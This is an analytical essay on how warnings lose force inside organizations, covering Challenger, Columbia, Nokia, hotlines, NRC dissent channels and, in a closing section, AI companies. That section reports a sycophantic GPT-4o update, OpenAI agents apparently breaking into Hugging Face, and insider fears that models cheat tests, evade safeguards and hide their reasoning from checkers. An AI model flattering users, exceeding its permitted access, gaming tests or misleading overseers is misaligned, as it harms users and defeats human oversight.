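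The two accounts also overlap. Vaughan describes a "structural secrecy" in which specialization kept senior managers from understanding the risk, as did the practice of condensing documents at each level of review, even though nobody was trying to conceal it. But the accounts call for different remedies. The engineers might have been able to use a hotline to headquarters to raise their objection on the last night, but it would have done little in 1984, when they would have told headquarters that the joint was an acceptable risk.

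### Columbia

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off during the launch of the shuttle Columbia and hit its left wing. Sixteen days later, during reentry, hot gas entered the damaged wing and destroyed the shuttle, killing all seven crew members. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board published its report that August.

While Columbia was still in orbit, NASA and its contractors had formed a team of engineers to assess the damage. The engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing. The board counted three requests for pictures, none of which succeeded. The head of the mission management team had one stopped after she asked around and found no formal requirement for the pictures. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped lead the assessment, drafted an email that said the refusal was "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but never sent it, and later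 explained that he did not want to bypass his chain of command.

Without pictures, the team relied on a computer model based on tests with small pieces of debris. One of the team's slides was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". "Conservatism" meant that the model tended to overestimate damage, but a manager could easily take it to mean that the wing was safe. Small type at the bottom of the slide gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches and that of the test debris as 3 cubic inches, a 640-fold difference. The board reprinted an analysis of this slide by Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of data, and criticized NASA's habit of using slides in place of technical papers.

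The warning then weakened further as it moved up. The engineers presented their results, with assumptions and uncertainties, to the manager of the mission's engineering support room. He summarized them aloud for the mission management team, and the board found that the uncertainties were lost at this step. The senior managers heard that the analysis showed no threat to the flight. The engineers had only failed to show that the wing was dangerous, which they could hardly have done without the pictures, and had not shown that it was safe.

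Normalization played a part here too. Foam had come off on many earlier flights, and NASA had begun to treat it as something to repair between missions. The board drew on Vaughan's work and devoted a chapter to the parallels with Challenger. Still, Columbia is a better example than Challenger of a warning that changed form, because each version is on record and the versions appeared only days apart.

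### Nokia

Nokia sold about half the world's smartphones in 2007, the year Apple released the iPhone, and agreed to sell its phone business to Microsoft in 2013. In *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (2016), Timo Vuori and Quy Huy trace part of the decline to two fears. They interviewed 76 people, including top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts, about the years 2005 to 2010.

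Nokia's top managers feared competitors and shareholders, so they pressed for new phones quickly, but they did not fully share how serious the threat was. Middle managers feared their superiors and one another more than Apple. They and their engineers knew that Symbian, Nokia's operating system, was falling behind and would take years to fix or replace. When a top manager demanded a date, promising one was safer than explaining why it was impossible. One middle manager declined to challenge a decision because he had a family and small children. The promises went into product plans, so top managers overrated the company's software and had less reason to pay for a long-term replacement. Few of them had the technical background to notice the mistake.

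This warning changed form mainly because of what people higher up asked for. A question such as "Can you ship by June?" prompts people to answer with a date, which leaves out the fact that the whole system is outdated.

The evidence about Nokia is weaker than the evidence about the shuttles, because no inquiry could compel testimony and the interviewees were explaining a famous failure after the fact. They also had reason to shift blame, middle managers to bosses who frightened them and top managers to subordinates who misled them. Top managers could buy an iPhone and compare it with Nokia's own products, so their subordinates' silence cannot fully explain the failure. Nokia might have lost to Apple and Google even if every report had been accurate.

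### Hindsight and selection

All three cases ended badly, so they are a poor guide to how often lost warnings cause failures. Suppose ten of 1,000 projects fail, and engineers give serious written warnings before nine of the failures but also before 30 percent of the successes. Investigators who study the ten failures will find a warning in nine of them and wonder how anyone could have ignored it. But managers received 306 such warnings, 297 of them about projects that succeeded, so a project with a warning had only about a 3 percent chance of failing. That risk may well be enough to stop a launch, but the decision is much harder than it looks to the investigators.

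The shuttle program had many competing warnings. The Columbia board counted more than 3,000 critical items flying under waivers. A manager in January 2003 did not know to look for foam, whereas anyone reading the records after the accident does.

Knowing the outcome also changes how likely it seems to have been. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some groups how it had ended, giving each a different ending. People tended to judge the ending they had read as more likely, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. An investigator who knows that the O-rings failed will probably find Boisjoly's memo clearer than its first readers did. Witnesses, too, may sincerely remember being more worried than they were.

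Records from before an accident partly protect against hindsight bias, which is one reason to take Vaughan's reconstruction seriously. The slide with the 640-fold difference and Rocha's unsent email both predate the loss of Columbia. But investigators chose those documents from thousands because they knew what had happened.

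## Channels that carry bad news around the chain of command

Rodney Rocha could have emailed his warning about Columbia's wing to almost anyone at NASA, but he did not want to go over his superiors' heads. A route around the chain of command helps only if people are willing to use it and someone acts on what they report. The usual remedies for upward distortion change different steps in that process.

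| Remedy | What it changes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Flatter structure | Fewer managers handle the report | The remaining managers have no time to listen |
| Skip-level meetings | A senior leader asks staff directly | Staff fear the leader, or nothing happens afterwards |
| Hotlines, ombuds offices and separate safety lines | The report has a second route | People distrust the route, or it ends with the same manager |
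| Access to raw evidence | Senior people see more than the summary | Nobody senior reads or understands it |
| Protection and training | Speaking up costs the speaker less | People still expect that nobody will act |

### Flatter structures

Removing a layer of managers removes a handoff but gives each remaining manager more people. If the earlier company with 512 staff cut its three levels of managers to two, each manager would have about 23 direct reports instead of 8. If a manager spends 40 percent of a 40-hour week on other work, as is typical in Gallup's data, the time available for each person would fall from three hours a week to about one.

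If each manager passes on 80 percent of the warnings they hear, cutting the number of handoffs from three to two raises the share that gets through from 51 to 64 percent. But if managers in the flatter company are busier and each passes on less than about 72 percent, fewer warnings get through than before.

A company can also avoid handoffs by letting the person with the information decide. Malenko describes a model by Harris and Raviv in which the boss also knows something useful. Delegation then works only if the subordinate's knowledge is sufficiently more valuable than the boss's, because the boss now has to pass that knowledge down. For example, an engineer can sensibly decide to repeat a failing test, but she may not know that another team is about to ship the same part.

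### Leaders who ask staff directly

In a skip-level meeting, a leader talks to people two or more levels down without their manager present. The leader hears the news in one conversation instead of through several handoffs, and can ask about whatever the managers' summaries left out.

A director with 64 engineers could meet each of them for half an hour every quarter by spending about two and a half hours a week. A vice president with 512 would need about 20 hours a week, so she has to choose whom to see. If five engineers know about a fault and she meets 50 of the 512 at random, she has a 40 percent chance of meeting at least one of the five. That engineer must then be willing to mention it, and Detert and Treviño's interviewees were more afraid of skip-level leaders than of their own supervisors.

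Hospitals have tested something similar in randomized trials. In *The Effect of Executive Walk Rounds on Nurse Safety Climate Attitudes*, Thomas, Sexton and colleagues (2005) randomly assigned 23 units of a teaching hospital to receive executive visits or no visits. An executive visited three times, four weeks apart, and asked staff what might harm patients. Afterwards, nurses in the visited units rated the safety climate at 78.3 out of 100, and nurses in the other units rated it at 77.9, a difference that chance could easily explain. Nurses who had joined a visit gave higher ratings than nurses in the control units who had not (81.0 against 74.9). However, nurses who already felt comfortable may have been more likely to join, so this comparison loses the benefit of random assignment.

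Tucker and Singer (2015), in *The Effectiveness of Management-by-Walking-Around*, randomly selected hospitals for an 18-month program in which senior managers watched front-line work, asked for ideas and helped to carry them out. Across 56 work areas, the program made performance worse on average. Areas did better if they tackled easy problems first or made a senior manager responsible for the fixes. These approaches were not randomly assigned, but the differences fit the research on futility, since staff have a reason to stop complaining when a leader collects complaints and fixes none of them.

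### Hotlines and later lawsuits

A hotline lets employees report a concern, often anonymously, to someone other than their manager. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires public companies in the United States to have such a system for accounting concerns. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analyzed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 of these companies. They explain that an employee may avoid reporting to her supervisor because he is part of the problem, she fears retaliation, or she wants to stay anonymous.

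Most of the reports (54.9 percent) were about personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, 15.7 percent were about illegal or unethical business practices, and 8.1 percent were about workplace safety. Only 0.7 percent concerned accounting, and that share declined after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offered money to people who took such concerns to the authorities. Because hotlines mostly receive complaints about conduct, the evidence on them applies only loosely to an engineer reporting a failing test.

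Stubben and Welch found that companies with more internal reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. This is consistent with reports helping managers fix problems early. If the number of reports mainly reflected how much was wrong at a company, companies with more reports should have faced more lawsuits.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) gives effect sizes from an earlier draft, which covered just over 900 companies. The effect sizes are for a one-standard-deviation increase in use of the internal whistleblowing system, a measure that combines the number of reports with other signs of activity.

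| Period | Pending lawsuits | Total settlements |
|---|---|---|
| Following year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% lower |
| Following three years | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% lower |

A company that would otherwise have faced 100 lawsuits over three years would face about 93. Stubben and Welch found no evidence that companies with busier hotlines also had more employees reporting to regulators.

The study was observational, so the hotlines may not be what prevented lawsuits. Companies that used them more were older and more profitable, while those with weak governance or signs of manipulated earnings used them less. Financial Advisor's *Whistleblowing Can Signal That Your Firm Is Doing Something Right* notes that larger and more profitable firms can afford better governance, which could prevent lawsuits by itself. But misconduct biases the comparison in the other direction, because it produces both reports and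 lawsuits. The true benefit could therefore be smaller or larger than these figures.

According to NAVEX Global (2018), the hotline vendor that supplied the data, compliance officers said many executive teams aimed for zero reports. A company can reach that goal by not telling employees that the hotline exists.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

An anonymous report protects the sender, but investigators may have trouble asking her questions. In a confidential system, someone knows who she is but keeps her name from the people who could punish her.

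American aviation adopted this approach after TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain near Washington in December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly survived the same mistake and reported it to their company. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration started a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took it over the following year and still runs it as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends in an account of what went wrong. NASA's analysts read it and may call with questions. They then remove the identifying details, return the strip of the form with the sender's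 name, and add the rest to a public database. They also alert the aviation authorities to urgent hazards.

If the FAA learns of a violation from a source other than the report, it generally waives the penalty for anyone who reported it within ten days, provided that the violation was inadvertent and involved neither a crime nor an accident. Fear of punishment therefore gives pilots a reason to report.

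The aviation reporting system has received well over a million reports, so people clearly use it. Its effect on accidents is much harder to measure, because aircraft, radar and training all improved over the same decades. The reports are also voluntary, so their number does not show how often a hazard occurs. An ordinary company would struggle to copy the system's main advantage, its independence, because a company's safety office and managers usually answer to the same chief executive.

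### Formal dissent at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American nuclear power plants, lets staff formally dispute its technical decisions under their own names. Its directive *NRC Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2023) sets out the steps. An employee first discusses her disagreement with her supervisor. If that fails, she can file a "non-concurrence" if the agency's position is still in draft, or a "differing professional opinion" if the agency has already adopted it. A panel of people who know the subject reviews a differing professional opinion and reports to a senior manager, who must give the employee a decision and the reasons for it. She can then appeal to the agency's top manager or, in some cases, to the commissioners.

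The directive allows 135 business days for a decision and 77 more for an appeal, about ten months in total, which is too slow for some disputes. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a case at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, where one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. The license allowed the reactor to run for ten days with one generator. The owner asked for 21 days and then up to 62, and NRC staff filed differing opinions against the approvals. A decision that took 135 business days, about six months, would come long after such an extension had expired. Senior managers can act sooner if a filing appears to concern an immediate danger.

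The agency has since set much shorter deadlines. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), it now aims to decide differing opinions in 11 to 21 business days and non-concurrences in 11 to 15. Non-concurrences used to take 59. The agency ranks each issue by its importance for safety, checks whether it has dealt with the same issue before, and frees reviewers from their other work. Two trial cases took an average of 7.5 days, but two cases are too few to show whether faster reviews are as thorough. To rank an issue, someone must also judge how serious it is before the full review, which is hardest when the problem is new.

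Staff use the two processes at most about ten times a year, while the agency makes thousands of decisions. Most disagreements may end in ordinary conversation, but some people are afraid to file. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) includes an internal study of reprisal that reports results from a 2015 staff survey. About 62 percent of employees said they would be willing to use the processes, and about 15 percent said they would not. Of those unwilling, 82 percent feared negative consequences, which is about 12 percent of everyone surveyed. About a third thought filing harmed careers, and half did not know.

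The fear had some basis. In 2010 the agency's inspector general confirmed that several people had received lower performance ratings just after filing a non-concurrence, but could not establish that the filings were the cause. In the 2015 survey, 20 percent of employees had heard of someone who drew a negative reaction for a differing view in the past year, yet the study found about five formal reports of reprisal in three years. Both numbers could be accurate, because one story can reach hundreds of colleagues, some victims never complain, and some stories may be wrong.

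According to the NRC's reprisal study, its data did not conclusively show a "chilled work environment", in which fear of raising concerns spreads beyond isolated cases. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, read the same evidence as showing that the agency had one. The share of employees who believed it was safe to speak up did rise from 45 percent in 1998 to 77 percent in 2015, although it had not changed significantly since 2009.

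### Why people avoid the channels they have

Anonymity protects people only when many others could have made the same report. If only three engineers ran a failing test, their manager can narrow an anonymous report about it to those three. So few Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) employees had filed differing views that the agency blacked out their survey answers before releasing the study, because the numbers might have identified them. In *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, a review for the NRC, Harrison (2018) adds that confidentiality is impractical for a non-concurrence because it comes from someone who worked on the draft.

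An ombudsman, a neutral person outside the chain of command who helps resolve conflicts, may be useful before anyone files. The ombudsman can talk through the options with the engineer or settle the dispute informally. Harrison found that NASA, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the drug company Pfizer all had one, and expected an ombudsman's skills to improve the NRC's processes more than any other change. Harrison based this expectation on interviews and documents, not a trial.

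People may also think it wrong to go around their boss, even when it is safe. IZA World of Labor lists both moral reasons and fear of retaliation as causes of reluctance to blow the whistle. Someone who believes a loyal employee never goes over the boss's head may see a hotline as a way to inform on colleagues, and a guarantee of anonymity would not change that belief.

Some employees give up on these channels because they never hear what happened to earlier reports. *Stifling Dissent*, by POGO, a group that monitors the US government, found that many federal employees considered dissent channels a waste of time, and that there were few public examples of a channel changing a policy. Some channels only inform leaders of a disagreement, while others also try to resolve it. Harrison reports that the FDA's staff survey results improved after the agency made differing opinions much more visible.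 Even a confidential system can publish what someone reported and what changed as a result.

Harrison also collected more than 400 concerns about the NRC's processes. Filers mostly worried about whether the processes worked, while the managers who decided the cases mostly worried about the effort involved. Harrison warns against judging a process by the number of filings, which can rise or fall for good or bad reasons.

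### Separate safety lines and raw evidence

When a safety engineer reports to the head of a product, her pay and promotion are decided by the person whose launch she may need to delay. A separate reporting line gives those decisions to someone else. The Columbia board recommended giving authority over technical requirements to people not responsible for the shuttle program's cost and schedule, and Harrison notes that NASA distinguishes technical authority from authority over cost and schedule.

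A safety team that is independent of the project may hear about problems later than the people inside it. Project staff may also treat the safety team like the auditors in Keil and colleagues' study, whose questions made software teams more evasive. And if both teams ultimately report to the same vice president, she can still block a warning.

Senior people depend less on reporting lines if they can look at the evidence themselves. For example, a director with eleven projects could choose one at random each week, read the original test results and compare them with the summary. Over a 13-week quarter, each project would have a 71 percent chance of being checked at least once. Managers would not know which week was theirs, so they would have a reason to write every summary carefully.

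This works only if the director understands what she reads. The senior physicians in the hospital surveys probably would, but many of Nokia's top managers would have learned little from Symbian's test results.

### Training people to speak up

A company can also try to make people more willing to report through the chain of command. Brykman and Maerz's experiment suggests that a welcoming leader can help, at least when the message isn't bad news.

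In *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (2016), Raemer, Kolbe and colleagues randomly assigned 71 experienced anesthesiologists to attend a 50-minute workshop on speaking up either before or after a simulated operation. During the simulation, a surgeon, a nurse and another anesthesiologist each did something the participant had reason to challenge. The workshop made no significant difference in any of the three situations.

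The trial could have missed a moderate effect. If half of the untrained doctors spoke up, a study of this size could reliably detect an improvement only if the workshop raised that share to about 80 percent. Even so, the result is a reason not to rely on a short course. The doctors hesitated most often because they were unsure about the problem itself, and a lesson on speaking up does little to resolve that uncertainty and nothing to change how their colleagues react.

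### The case for going through the manager

Letting subordinates bypass their managers can also make an organization worse at hiring. *Strategic Recruiting and the Chain of Command* (Friebel and Raith, 2000) models a top manager who hires a middle manager without knowing whether he suits the job. The middle manager finds out whether he does, then decides how hard to look for a good subordinate. The top manager sees only their joint output. A good subordinate under an unsuitable manager may try to tell the top manager and take the middle manager's job, which gives an unsuitable manager a reason not to look hard for a good subordinate.

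Suppose a poor manager keeps his job only if his project succeeds, which happens 70 percent of the time with an able subordinate and 50 percent with a weak one. If subordinates cannot go over his head to the top manager, he should hire the able one. But suppose they can, and that even when the project succeeds, the able subordinate has a 40 percent chance of convincing the top manager to replace him. The manager's chance of keeping his job is then 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent, so he is safer hiring the weak one. The company gets a worse team and still does not discover the poor manager, because it has nobody good enough to replace him.

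In the full model, completely open communication can be best for the company only if the top manager has some control over hiring, future output matters more than present output, or openness has benefits unrelated to exposing poor managers. Early warning of a dangerous fault is one such benefit, so the model is a weaker argument against a safety hotline than against a general invitation to criticize one's boss. However, a report that a test is failing often reflects on the manager who approved the design, so safety warnings are hard to separate from criticism of managers.

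Friebel and Raith suggest that others could share in hiring decisions, or that the company could pay a manager who loses his job to a subordinate despite good results. The payment is enough only if his job is not much better than what he could get elsewhere. He could also protect himself in other ways, such as by not training an able subordinate or by speaking badly of her. They give no data on how often managers do any of this. They do note that complaints about a bypass often come from the manager who was left out rather than the executive who received the extra message, which is hard to explain if overload is the only problem.

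Overload is still a problem, because a vice president who hears from everyone has to sort the reports herself, and she knows less about each project than its manager does. Stubben and Welch also mention that an employee who expects to lose her job may file a frivolous complaint to gain legal protection as a whistleblower. The investigation can take weeks and harm an innocent manager's reputation.

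Managers can also lose the authority they need to do their jobs. Suppose an engineer asks for a two-week delay and her manager has good reasons to refuse. She goes to the director, who hears only her side and grants the delay. The rest of the team learns to take requests straight to the director, who then makes the manager's decisions with less information than the manager had. The manager also becomes the last to hear about faults he could have fixed in an afternoon.

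The NRC's rule that staff should talk to their supervisor first avoids much of this, but it gives a vindictive supervisor early notice of who is about to complain. A company could make an exception for concerns about the supervisor. For everything else, it could set a time limit, so that an engineer who has had no answer after a week can go to the director without permission.

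## How warnings have traveled inside AI companies

The leading AI companies are growing fast enough to gain most of a management layer in about two years. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to the filing for its share offering, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had roughly 770 employees in November 2023, when most of them signed a letter asking the board to reinstate Sam Altman as chief executive. The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026* relays a Financial Times report, which Reuters could not verify, that OpenAI had 4,500 employees by March 2026 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year.

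| Company and period | Growth in staff | Layers added with a span of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, end of 2024 to September 2026 | 5.6-fold | 0.83 |
| OpenAI, November 2023 to March 2026 | 5.8-fold | 0.85 |
| OpenAI, rest of 2026 (planned) | 1.8-fold | 0.28 |

The last column is only arithmetic, since either company could have given its managers more direct reports instead. The headcounts are better evidence of how new the staff are. Even if nobody who worked at Anthropic in 2024 had left, at least 82 percent of its staff in September 2026 would have joined within the previous 21 months. Most of them have had little time to learn how their managers take bad news.

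Reorganizations shorten that time further. OpenAI's planned hiring followed an internal "code red" in December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3. Altman reportedly paused side projects and moved teams to speed up development.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, does not report a separate headcount for Google DeepMind, which Google created in 2023 by merging a laboratory in California with one in London. According to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI*, researchers kept working on separate continents, which complicated decisions and frustrated people at both sites. In August 2026 the co-founder Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control and became chair. ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up* reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously chief technology officer, now leads the division. He works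 in California, which may speed up decisions about Gemini but puts anyone in London with bad news about it farther from the person in charge.

One Google employee told reporters that chief executive Sundar Pichai and co-founder Sergey Brin were regulars on the floor where the Gemini staff work. An engineer there could in principle show a failing test directly to the head of the company. But Detert and Treviño's interviewees were often afraid of leaders that senior, and Brin had urged staff in a February 2025 memo to stop "building nanny products", according to NBC Los Angeles' *AI research takes a backseat to profits*. A researcher who wants to delay a release on safety grounds might reasonably wonder whether Brin would see the delay as the same kind of overprotectiveness.

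AI companies say little in public about whom their safety teams report to. One of the few direct statements came during a legal dispute over a mass shooting, when OpenAI denied that its investigators report to its head of global affairs.

### Four episodes and where the warning stopped

Four episodes since 2025 have left enough of a public record to ask how far a warning traveled.

| Episode | Who noticed | How far it got | Classification |
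|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Expert testers | The people deciding on the launch | Heard and overruled, possibly softened first |
| Tumbler Ridge account, June 2025 | An automated system, then about a dozen staff | Company leadership | Heard and overruled |
| Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | The victim | OpenAI linked it to its own agents a week after it ended | Unknown |
| Medicare portal breach, June 2026 | Unknown | OpenAI knew in August, the Australian government on September 10 | Delayed to outsiders, unknown inside |

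No episode in the table counts as unsaid, but silence leaves no record for a journalist or a court to find.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, a tendency known as sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew it four days later and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

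Before each release, experienced staff spend time talking to the new model in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some of these testers said the update felt slightly off, but the automated tests looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this "the wrong call".

The testers' unease reached the people who made the decision, so a hotline or a skip-level meeting would have changed nothing. The decision-makers had more reason than they realized to trust the testers' impressions over the favorable measurements, because those measurements were not independent of the fault. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and OpenAI also uses those ratings to judge its user trials. If people tend to like a model that agrees with them, training on their approval makes the model more agreeable,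 and the change will then score well in a trial that measures approval.

The warning was also vague. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Perhaps they couldn't yet name what bothered them, or perhaps they knew and put it tactfully, like the engineer who suggested "another look" at her test results. It's impossible to tell from OpenAI's post, which only summarizes what the testers said. If one of them wrote "this thing will agree with anything", somebody may have softened that to "slightly off" before the launch decision, or later while drafting the post.

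The remark deserved more weight if testers rarely made it. Suppose one update in ten has a serious flaw and the testers always notice. If they call half of all updates slightly off, an update they describe that way has a 20 percent chance of a serious flaw. If they say it of only one in five, the chance is 50 percent. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but doesn't say what testers thought of the others.

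Some of the relevant knowledge was elsewhere in the company. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but none of this had led to a test that updates had to pass. The gap was between research and product rather than between a subordinate and a boss. Rosie Campbell, a former employee, has described OpenAI as becoming more siloed, which would make such gaps more likely.

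OpenAI promised to treat personality and other behavior as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when the concern rests on impressions and user trials look good. In the earlier inequality, this raises p, the chance that someone acts on what a tester says. Staff will probably judge the promise by how OpenAI responds the next time a tester has a bad feeling close to a launch date.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

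On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, and then herself. The previous June, OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account over conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to a Wall Street Journal article summarized in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, drawing on the same article, adds that some employees saw a possible real threat, while others doubted that the case met the standard for involving the police. The company's leadership banned the account and chose not to alert the police.

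OpenAI responds that it refers a user to the police only if there is an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm, and that it had identified no credible or imminent planning. The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* reports that the company contacted the police after the attack. OpenAI also says that the suspect had opened a second account, which it did not discover until after the attack.

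The victims' lawyers describe the same decision differently. Families of seven victims sued in April 2026, and 30 more people who were at the school filed complaints on September 2. According to WXXI News' *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), the complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but were overruled by the global affairs team under Chris Lehane, which handles public relations and policy. British Columbia has since sued as well, according to Moon's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

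Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision or that the investigators report to him in any way. He also denied that political or public-relations factors played any role. In the statement NPR quoted, Kwon didn't say whether the investigators had recommended calling the police.

In both versions, staff raised the possibility of calling the police and somebody above them decided against it. The versions differ on who made that decision and whether the staff were divided, which affects what the company should fix. If the decision-makers read the conversations and applied the rule in good faith, the rule may be too strict. If they read only a summary, someone may have reduced a split among a dozen people to "does not meet the threshold", and an executive would not have known that several of them wanted to call the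 police.

The choice was harder than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI has to weigh users' privacy and the harm a mistaken police visit can do against the risk of violence, and nobody outside the company knows how many equally alarming accounts belonged to people who never became violent.

This is weak evidence about how freely OpenAI's staff report problems with their own work. The reviewers' job was to assess dangerous accounts, and the bad news was about a stranger, so none of them had to tell a boss that something they had built was failing.

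### Two incidents with little on record about the inside

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, OpenAI did not establish until four days later, on July 20, that its own agents had probably carried it out.

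Those dates are consistent with nobody at the company having noticed anything, or with an engineer having seen odd activity and waited to be sure before mentioning it. Only the second would be a failure of upward reporting, and a faster channel would have helped only then.

The Medicare case has a longer gap. A portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was breached in June 2026. OpenAI knew about the breach in August and reported it to the Australian government on September 10, 10 to 40 days later. The government heard late, but the delay could have arisen at any of several points. An employee might have told her manager the same afternoon, and lawyers might then have spent weeks checking the facts. Or a manager might have waited for certainty before telling anyone senior. The dates also don't show whether anyone at OpenAI had suspected something in June or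 July.

The date of a public disclosure is a poor measure of how quickly news traveled inside a company. Executives can learn of a problem within an hour and the public a month later, so a slow announcement is weak evidence that junior employees kept quiet.

### What staff say

AI company employees have often voiced concerns about AI in general. In February 2026, Axios (2026) reported that insiders at OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere had quit in protest or gone public with their fears. In August, after the Hugging Face attack, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) quoted a source who said there was "a lot of real concern internally right now from researchers".

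The concern became much more public on September 8, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". A New York Times article republished by The Irish Times describes the reaction, based on interviews with a dozen employees at several companies. One Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying. It's just public-facing now." People at OpenAI, Meta and Google discussed his posts in office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners. Six of those interviewed said some workers were now urging top executives to pause development.

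Other current employees spoke under their own names. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said there was a more than 10 percent chance that AI could "kill all humans" within ten years. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called on companies to slow down. Some staff joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed.

Their executives largely agreed with them. Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead no matter the consequences "seems absurd" once one takes the stakes seriously (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Altman told a staff meeting that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that Saturday calling for slower progress. Both companies were preparing to go public, and people familiar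 with the matter said they feared that an agreement to pause would break antitrust law.

On November 24, 2026, Axios published a report based on more than two dozen sources familiar with discussions inside Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Daily Sabah's summary, insiders had two main worries about unreleased models. The first was that rewarding models for passing tests during training can teach them to cheat and get around safeguards. The second was that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning or give explanations designed to satisfy the people checking them. Some insiders thought these problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Mint also reports that several workers doubted that management takes safety seriously.

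An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back releases even if doing so hurt the company. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security. Some employees feared that executives would put profits first, and IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the Axios report includes no response from executives to that concern.

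The report draws on more than two dozen sources, which is a lot for a news story but a small fraction of the roughly 10,000 people who work at the two companies. The sources also chose to talk to a reporter, so they are probably more worried than their colleagues, or more convinced that nobody inside will act. The report is good evidence that serious disagreement exists, but poor evidence of how common it is. The same applies to the interviews after Coxon's resignation.

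In the Axios account, researchers and executives seem to know about the same test results and disagree about what to do. Such disagreement can lead to a disaster as surely as ignorance can, but better upward reporting would not prevent it.

### General worry and specific bad news

A researcher who warns publicly that AI might kill everyone may still not tell her manager that last week's safety test was broken. Her public warning criticizes a whole industry, including competitors, and her own chief executive may have said something similar, but reporting the broken test may embarrass a colleague, delay a launch and lead people to ask why she didn't notice sooner.

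The earlier inequality shows how one person could do both. Suppose the researcher expects a benefit of 5 from either statement, values the effort of making either at 1, and would count a reputation as a troublemaker as a loss of 30. If she sees a 2 percent chance of getting that reputation by publicly calling for caution, the effort and expected loss total 1.6, which is less than the benefit, so she posts. After her manager has presented her test results to a vice president, she finds that her test program counted crashed runs as passes. If she puts the risk of admitting this at 25 percent, the total is 8.5, so she says nothing, even though she speaks up on most subjects and her colleagues would call her outspoken.

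Sherf and colleagues found that voice and silence vary independently, which supports the same conclusion. An executive who reads a hundred anxious messages from staff about the future of humanity may conclude that they tell him everything, even if none of the messages mentions the test program.

But voicing general worry can also be risky. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that lobbies for AI regulation, told the New York Times that people had long kept quiet in public because they were "very scared" of seeming too alarmist. Urging an executive to pause development also challenges the plan that the company's revenue depends on. Money may discourage both kinds of candor. On June 30, 2026, Anthropic's outstanding stock options were worth about $98 billion on paper, and holders could not yet exercise about $48 billion of that. An employee who expects to lose unvested options if she is dismissed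 has a strong reason to avoid a fight with her manager.

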